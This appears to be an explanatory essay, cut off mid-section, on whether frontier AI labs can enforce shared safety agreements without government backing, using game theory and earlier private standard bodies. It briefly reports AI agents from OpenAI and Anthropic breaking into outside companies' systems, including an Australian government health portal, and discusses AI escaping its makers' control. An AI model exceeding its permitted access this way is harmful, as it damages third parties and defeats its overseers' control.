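# Whether AI Companies Can Enforce Shared Safety Rules Without Government, and What Earlier Private Standard Bodies Show

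## What AI companies have agreed and what enforcement means

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, frontier companies have accepted several shared-norms agreements, which are sets of safety rules that competitors adopt in common. The rules cover matters such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and letting outsiders check the results. Nearly all the rules are voluntary, which raises the question of what happens when a company finds one expensive to follow. Chemical makers, diamond dealers, film studios, stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators have faced the same problem with rules they wrote for themselves, some with close government backing and some without it.

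### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the most prominent of these agreements, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most large AI models run on. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the same meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

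The document is one page long and describes four layers of control. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its wording. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (the degree to which a model does what its makers intend) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack into technical systems. This clause responds to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that faults are fixed, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board oversees these layers, receives their reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

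The Accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, no date by which the four layers must exist, and no body empowered to decide whether a signatory has complied. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, pointed out that the Accord has no legal weight and that its operative verb is "should", although the closing lines describe each company as committed to the controls. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*, reported that he also promised to name an overseer within days and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not say who would sit on the committee or what it could do.

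The outside audit comes closest to real enforcement, but its design is weak. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The auditor reports its findings to a committee of the audited company's own board. If an auditor found that monitoring had failed at one signatory, the other five would have no right under the Accord to be told, so they could hardly respond.

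That arrangement follows from the document's opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg and Huang had both argued for this principle against advocates of industry-wide coordination. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the four layers add little to what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had recently said they would accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. The Center considered a line near the end more significant, in which the signatories agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, because it might provide some of the antitrust protection Amodei had been asking for.

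### Earlier promises and later plans

The Accord had a predecessor under the previous administration. In July 2023 President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to share information about risks and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. In his speech, published as The White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden also called for legislation, though the bills he described concerned personal data and advertising to children. A company that broke its commitments in 2023 risked little more than embarrassment. The companies presented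 the commitments as a stopgap, to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in the same month, and Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. Much of its published work describes practice. For example, its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) catalogues the safeguards that members use or are researching and the known limits of each. It does not cover organisational security, risk governance or safety culture. Such a catalogue can help engineers a good deal, but it sets no rules that members must follow.

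The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more exact. Sixteen companies made them at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies outside the United States, such as Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Each company agreed to publish a safety policy stating what level of severe risk it would treat as intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. They also accepted a deadline of the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

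Each company writes its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments and can revise them later. A company that breaches them is therefore breaking rules it controls, and the signatories attached no penalty for doing so. These voluntary promises may still become obligations to a regulator. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from other high-risk industries, and observe that new legislation increasingly builds such policies into its reporting requirements.

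By 2026 some of the companies wanted an institution as well as promises. In July Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI with US government backing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the body could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to police its own members. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of this proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

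On 24 September the technology news site The Information reported the plan in more detail and gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first sought federal oversight. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and went as far as drafting an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, so SAFA is independent of government partly because of the government's own instructions.

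According to the same account, SAFA would have four tasks. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, define what labs must do to fulfil the promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources for the job. The group also had not settled who would join. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and the planners expected Meta and many developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) to fall outside the first round. Some people in the industry worried that this would create a barrier to entry for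 those developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the whole effort because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation.

SAFA is best treated as a plan. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the name, the tasks and the launch date of late 2026 or early 2027 come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The candidates they named to lead it included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, but the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. None of the four tasks is a punishment. Accreditation comes closest, since SAFA could presumably withdraw it, but withdrawal would first hurt an auditor rather than a lab.

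The newest text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is also the loosest. King Charles III launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. They came out of a meeting he called in Scotland in September and confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, arranged afterwards, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that helped develop them, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The companies agreed to the principles, but none formally signed them, and there is no enforcement or reporting requirement, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

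Some of the principles are specific. One requires that humans make any decision to kill or convict a person, or to deny someone care or liberty. Others are so broad that nobody could establish a breach. One of these holds that prudence at the frontier is common sense, which gives an assessor nothing to measure. On the gravest matters, such as bioweapons and AI that copies itself unaided, the drafters wrote that red lines should require international agreement, which leaves the problem to states.

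### Three jobs and a reason to join

Enforcement here means detecting breaches of a rule and imposing consequences serious enough to deter them. Different people can do these jobs.

Enforcing a shared rule requires someone to detect breaches. This is hard in AI because much of the relevant conduct takes place inside companies, often months before the public sees a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation as well as individual systems, including the models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper also proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show what a given audit can establish. The lowest level would be the baseline for all frontier AI, and the next would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The paper also calls for credible oversight of the auditors, who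 may otherwise overlook problems their clients don't want found.

Even when a safety rule is public, someone has to judge whether the facts amount to a breach. A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that the company wrote for itself, shows why. Critics said that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside readers, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

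Someone then has to punish companies that break a rule. The punishment may be a fine, expulsion, bad publicity or the loss of a trusted label. It may also come from a gatekeeper, which is a firm that controls something companies need, such as computing power or insurance, and can withhold it.

A little arithmetic connects the three jobs. Suppose that a company gains an amount *g* by breaking a rule, that the chance of detection is *p*, that the chance of an adverse judgment after detection is *q*, and that the punishment costs the company *F*. A company that cares only about money will keep the rule when

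*p* × *q* × *F* > *g*.

In a hypothetical case, if early release of a model is worth $100 million, the chance of detection is one half and the chance of an adverse judgment is 40 per cent, the punishment has to exceed $500 million to deter it. A heavier punishment can in principle make up for weak detection or weak judging, but the required sum grows quickly.

A private body usually cannot raise the punishment *F* as far as it likes, because its members can leave. If membership is worth *V* to a company and leaving is free, the company will leave before it accepts a punishment larger than *V*, so *V* is the upper limit on *F*. *V* consists mostly of club benefits, which only members in good standing receive, such as a label that customers trust or early warning of an attack on another member's systems. The limit is lower when companies can free ride, meaning they enjoy an agreement's benefits,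 such as a calmer public and a less anxious legislature, without bearing its burdens. The more of those benefits a company can get from outside, the less membership is worth to it.

This limit is not absolute. Walking out publicly may damage a company's reputation, and a gatekeeper can refuse to serve a company whether or not it belongs to a standard body. Governments can also raise the limit.

### How much government stands behind a private rule

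Government backing means any state support for a private rule. It has four levels, and each higher level makes it harder for a company to avoid punishment by leaving.

| Rung | What the state contributes | What a company escapes by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the general law | Every penalty except bad publicity and the refusals of gatekeepers |
| Regulatory threat | The prospect of imposed rules if the industry fails to control itself | The private penalty, at the risk of bringing on the public rules |
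| Courts enforcing contracts | Judges who hold a member to what it signed | Future obligations, but not penalties it already owes |
| Delegated statutory power | A law that makes membership compulsory or gives the body's rulings legal force | Nothing, unless it leaves the trade or the country |

The Dumfries House Principles are at the lowest level of enforcement. The White House Accord is slightly higher, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify" the four layers into law over time. This is only a weak threat of legislation. On the day of the signing, Trump also said that he would never stifle the technology's growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

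In September 2026, more than twenty other countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. It is uncertain how much such plans worry American labs while their own government shows little interest in rules.

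None of the AI agreements is a contract that one signatory could sue another for breaking. Hassabis's proposal pointed to the strongest kind of enforcement, because its model, FINRA, has powers that rest on federal law, and American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. SAFA, as The Information described it, would copy FINRA's form but have no statute behind it. In other industries, bodies that called themselves private often had the support of a regulator, a court or a bill being drafted, and their successes may owe more to that support than to anything the members did for one another.

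People disagree about what AI companies can achieve without government enforcement. Some think the companies can police each other, because every lab stands to lose from a rival's disaster and the labs together control benefits that each of them wants. Others think private rules bind only when a government backs them, because a company under enough competitive pressure will otherwise cheat or leave. A third group objects to the agreement itself, arguing that rivals who jointly decide what to build, and how fast, are forming a cartel that may serve them better than it serves the public.

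## The view that companies can police each other

The lab leaders who most favour cooperation want more than private rules. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants an American-led international forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three still think companies can do a good deal before any government acts. They describe two ways rivals might hold each other to safety rules. A company may copy a rival's safety practices because they win staff and customers. It may also keep a bargain because it expects the others to abandon the bargain if it cheats.

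### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) calls the copying mechanism the "race to the top" and explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he thinks it works. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and some job candidates choose that company because of the practice. Amodei asks these candidates to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure. Safety research also spreads more directly, since anyone can use a method once its inventors publish it.

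This mechanism works without an agreement or an inspector. A company that lags behind on safety loses recruits and sales, and it cannot avoid that loss by quitting a standards body. Amodei adds that the effect is stronger when the market leader sets the example. He admits that this creates a tension, because staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The best evidence for the mechanism is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), and some companies later built similar filters against requests for help with bioweapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Rivalry was probably not the only cause,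 since METR was also promoting such policies and governments were involved in the Seoul commitments.

Fear of embarrassment may influence companies as much as the need to recruit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls that he and METR designed these policies on the assumption that a company will work hard to avoid missing a standard it has publicly set for itself. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, believes the policy made the company's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He is judging his own employer, but he also does not think that either the old policy or its 2026 replacement could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

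Customer behavior also gives the theory some support. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) noted that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon in early 2026. But customers were rewarding a public stand in a widely reported dispute. They have no comparable way to reward a lab for monitoring a model it uses only internally.

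A failure may harm people who are not customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of outside companies. Aditya Sinha points out in a New Indian Express column (2026) that customers' choices don't penalize companies for this kind of harm, because it falls on third parties. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes a simulation in which news coverage provides the missing pressure. The simulated developers, who are self-interested, often learn to make safe products when the media expose their misdeeds. They stop when the coverage is unreliable or safety becomes too expensive.

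Expense is the more serious problem for frontier AI. Anthropic says it could afford its current safeguards on its own but that stronger ones may prove impossible without collective action. Its example is protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has called "currently not possible". Rivals cannot copy a practice that no company can afford to start. Even when some companies do copy a practice, others may not. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the "adoption problem", because competition can push companies to be safer without ensuring that every relevant developer is safe enough. If one careless lab can cause a disaster, improving the average lab's conduct leaves much of the danger in place.

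### Speed and expertise

Supporters of private rules also argue that companies can act sooner than legislatures and know more about the technology. Altman expected Congress to pass a "basic framework" after he first testified there in 2023, but it never did. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said this was because it was hard to know what to regulate without slowing innovation, and hard to get Congress to do anything big. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be running within months. Under his plan, reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would start by voluntarily handing over models up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements could follow once the tests had proved effective.

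OpenAI took up the same idea in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support", but wanted them to complement federal law, not replace it. Altman told a conference that month that it was "great for our industry" to want to coordinate and make sure it had enough time to work safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, goes a little further and would prefer the labs to design mechanisms for pacing AI themselves before the US government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

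The claim about speed is fairly well supported for written policies, which the companies published long before any American law required them. It is weaker for institutions, since SAFA, which grew out of Hassabis's plan, may not launch until 2027.

Expertise is harder to judge. The labs know more about their models than Congress does, but they may not know enough to apply their own rules. Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Companies trying to enforce a common threshold would face the same ambiguity, and each would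 have a commercial reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

### Why a rival might keep a bargain

Some rules are too burdensome for any company to adopt alone, so they need an agreement. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with this exchange. About 1,200 employees of AI companies made a similar point in a petition that July, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

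A prisoner's dilemma can model two companies that have agreed on a safety rule and, in each period, either comply or cheat. Let *R* be a company's payoff when both comply, *T* its payoff when it cheats and its rival complies, and *P* its payoff when both cheat. *T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*, and a company that complies while its rival cheats gets the lowest payoff. If there is only one period, each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

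Repetition can change this, because a company that cheats today may lose the agreement tomorrow. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company gives to a payoff one period ahead compared with the same payoff now. Suppose that each company complies until it sees the other cheat and then abandons the deal for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A company that always complies receives *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A company that cheats receives *T* once and *P* ever after, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Comparing the two totals, compliance pays when

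*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what a company gains by cheating while its rival still complies. The denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the rival responds. If *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so *d* must be at least 0.50. At that value, complying and cheating are both worth 6.

This calculation assumes that the rival notices the breach after one period. If the breach stays hidden for *L* periods, the cheat receives *T* in each of them before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes

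*d*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the same payoffs, *d* must be at least 0.71 when *L* = 2 and 0.84 when *L* = 4. Secrecy therefore makes the agreement harder to sustain, even if companies eventually discover every breach.

The race may also end, for example because one company gains a lead that nobody can close, and then there is no agreement left to lose. Let *h* be the chance in each period that the race ends for good, and let *b* be the weight the company would give to the next period if the race were certain to continue. Then *d* = *b*(1 − *h*). With *b* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.3, *d* is 0.665, which is enough to sustain the deal when *L* = 1. When *L* = 2, the deal fails because *d*<sup>2</sup> is 0.44, which is below 0.50.

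| Periods a breach stays hidden (*L*) | Lowest *d* that sustains the deal | Highest *h* that sustains it when *b* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | about 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 25% |
| 4 | 0.84 | about 11% |

How worrying this is depends on the length of a period. At *d* = 0.665, the deal can hold if a breach stays hidden for up to about 1.7 periods. If the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, rivals have about twenty months to find the breach, but if it has the same chance of ending each quarter, they have about five. An agreement could therefore work while companies expect a long race and fail once they believe it is close to ending, with no change in the rules or inspections.

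The grim trigger has one clear advantage over a private fine, because a company cannot escape it by resigning. The punishment is the end of the agreement, and resigning also ends it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the example, payoffs simply stop when the race ends. But a company that has been cheating is more likely to be in front at that point, and being in front may be worth a great deal. If that prospect raised *T* from 5 to 9, *d* would have to reach 0.75 even when *L* = 1, and the deal with *d* = 0.665 would collapse. A risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because a company that expects reckless development to destroy its own business will put a lower value on *T*, and perhaps a much lower value on *P*.

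The condition also does not guarantee good behaviour when it holds. A company will comply if it expects its rival to comply, but mutual cheating is stable too, because no company gains by being the only one to follow the rule.

The threat to abandon the deal forever may also be hard to believe. After a breach, both companies would do better to repair the agreement than to race indefinitely, and a potential cheat knows this. The threat is even harder to believe with six companies, because ending the agreement to punish one also punishes the four uninvolved companies, which might reasonably decide to overlook a small breach. And if companies sometimes suspect a breach that never happened, a grim trigger will eventually destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

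Finally, *R*, *T* and *P* are payoffs to companies, so two labs could be content to keep a very lax rule indefinitely. When labs enforce a safety agreement by going back to racing, the public also bears the risks of the race.

### Models built for the AI race

Some theorists deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from 2026, starts from the possibility that the winner's own AI escapes control and ruins everyone. Suppose a company gets 0 if nobody builds the dangerous system, gains *W* if it wins safely, and loses *D* in a catastrophe. If catastrophe has probability *x*, the expected value of building alone is (1 − *x*)*W* − *xD*, which is negative when *x* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side will prefer to hold back when the risk is above 10 per cent, provided that the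 other side also holds back.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Each hunter prefers to hunt a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if the other seems likely to leave. The parties need assurance more than punishment, since neither gains by cheating on a partner who complies. This argument is hopeful, but it depends on what executives believe. A chief executive who puts the risk at 2 per cent, or who sees winning as the chance of a lifetime, is still in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain by cheating even if the others complied. One such executive may be enough to undermine the other labs' assurance.

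In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms will slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises.

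The outcome depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, the firms race, and pacing the technology to match safety research cannot last. When risk is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing even though both would be better off pacing.

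Secrecy matters in this model, as it does in the simpler arithmetic. Firms can hide internal capabilities until they deploy them. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also calls such evaluators the key to verifying any pacing agreement, although he expects that some forms of coordination will need government support. Estimating how long breaches stay hidden inside real labs would require evidence that no model can provide.

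More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that cannot reverse a decision to stop and are unsure whether their rival is rational or will race whatever happens. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait, and neither firm stops if both do this. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. This suggests that evaluators would help more if the companies also agreed on a date to slow down together.

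*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models governments instead of companies. Most of the team work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it.

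Different values of these variables produce four types of world. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause. In Preemption, each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, so both race. In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each worries that the other will take advantage, which makes it a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether the technology is possible also helps, because neither side can be confident that racing would succeed.

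If the model applies to companies at all, its implications for them are mixed. Preemption is most likely when rivals are nearly level, as the leading American labs are. But the advantage of winning could be smaller for companies than for states, because a company that loses the race loses its market, while a state may fear for its security. Subversion is perhaps the most realistic danger for an agreement among the top three labs, since a lab that is behind has the most to gain from ignoring the agreement.

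The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. Commitment devices can improve the outcome in some of these markets. So can consolidation, although it raises concerns about monopoly.

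All these models assume that the players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave. They paired participants in a game where unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps per round and safe development one step. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

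Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Both patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The participants were not executives, and each player's risk fell on that player alone, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, the findings suggest that people retaliate, as the grim trigger requires, but respond less to the size of a danger than the stag-hunt argument assumes. A habit of matching the rival's last move can also start a race as easily as deter one.

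### Fisheries, canals and AI labs

The best empirical evidence that groups can enforce their own rules comes from people who share natural resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics largely for studying such groups. Each fisher gains by catching more, but if everyone does so the fishery collapses, so the problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the common assumption that people in this position cannot make credible promises without an outside enforcer. Fishers, herders and farmers who share irrigation water have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished rule-breakers.

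Communication alone can help people cooperate. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reported that participants in experiments took less from a shared resource and earned more together when they could communicate, contrary to the predictions of game theory. AI companies can easily meet this condition, since the White House Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings and their leaders already talk to one another.

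Ostrom also identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tend to share, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies them to AI. One is a clear boundary around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. The handful of companies that train the most capable American models would be easy to name. The boundary around the danger is much less clear, because Chinese labs and developers of open models can add to the danger without joining any agreement, and the group of frontier companies keeps changing. Another feature is that the people bound by the rules can help change them. The founders of SAFA would have that power, but a company that joined later might not.

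The labs differ most from a fishing village in how they can be monitored. In Ostrom's cases, the monitors are the users themselves or people who answer to them. A farmer can walk along the canal and see who has opened a gate out of turn, but OpenAI cannot look inside Google's data centres. Embedded evaluators could do this monitoring, but Sinha objects that each lab currently invites and contracts its own. The evaluators would come closer to Ostrom's model if they answered to all the companies in the agreement and could report what they found at one company to the others.

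Successful commons also punish in steps, with light penalties for first or minor offences and heavier ones for serious or repeated offences. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists the context of the offence as one factor in setting the penalty, which leaves room for honest mistakes. None of the AI agreements has such a scale. The labs could build one from things they already control, starting with a private warning, then disclosure to the other members, then exclusion from shared security information, and finally expulsion. Without one, their main threat against a rival is to give up the agreement, which is too drastic a response to a late report or a skipped test.

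The cases also differ in how long the parties expect to deal with each other. Families who share a canal expect to need it, and each other, for generations, so their *d* is close to 1. They can also recover from a bad year in which somebody cheated. Several AI executives believe the decisive part of their race will last only a few years, and some of the accidents they fear would leave no later round in which to punish anyone.

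## The view that private rules need a government behind them

Many people doubt that AI labs can police one another as farmers along a canal do, and want a government to back the labs' rules. They generally accept that companies may write standards and that private experts may check them, but they argue that companies will follow those standards only while a government is ready to act against companies that break them.

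### Where private punishment runs short

Punishing a rival costs the company that does it, while every member shares the benefit. Suppose pursuing a breach would cost one lab $10 million in staff time, legal risk and lost goodwill, and the resulting deterrence would be worth $30 million, shared equally by six labs. The group would gain $20 million, but the lab that acted would spend $10 million to receive $5 million, so each lab would wait for another to act. A standards body with its own staff and membership fees could pay for the investigation. But its members would still have reason to prefer a lenient precedent, since any of them could be investigated next.

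Outside assessors feel a similar reluctance. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A careless company can also stay out, and it has the strongest reason to, because the rules would change its conduct the most. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it, but only within its territory. An American law would do little about a Chinese lab with no business in the United States.

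People harmed by a breach may have no say in an agreement among labs. An OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. None of the labs' agreements gave Australia a way to complain or to demand a penalty. A lab's rivals and customers have little reason of their own to punish conduct that hurts only outsiders.

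Fear of new laws can give companies a reason to follow private rules, but their effort may fade if the fear does. Suppose that a voluntary safety programme costs a company *c*, that a new law would cost it *K*, and that the programme lowers the chance of the law by *r*. If the company cares only about money and the programme brings no other benefit, it will keep the programme while *rK* > *c*. If the law would cost $1 billion and the programme lowers its chance by five percentage points, the programme is worth up to $50 million to the company. The programme is worth nothing to the company if the government rules out legislation or is certain to legislate whatever companies do, because *r* is then zero. A threat of legislation therefore works best when politicians make it conditional on the companies' behaviour.

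The threat of US government action grew in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If this argument is right, the labs should take their promises more seriously in 2027 than they did when they signed the Accord. Better behaviour would not prove the argument, however, because growing alarm about the models themselves could have the same effect.

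### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how a state can make cooperation work. Ayres and Braithwaite picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator uses most, forms the wide base. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a company's licence and permanent loss of that licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company resists and moves back down when the company reforms.

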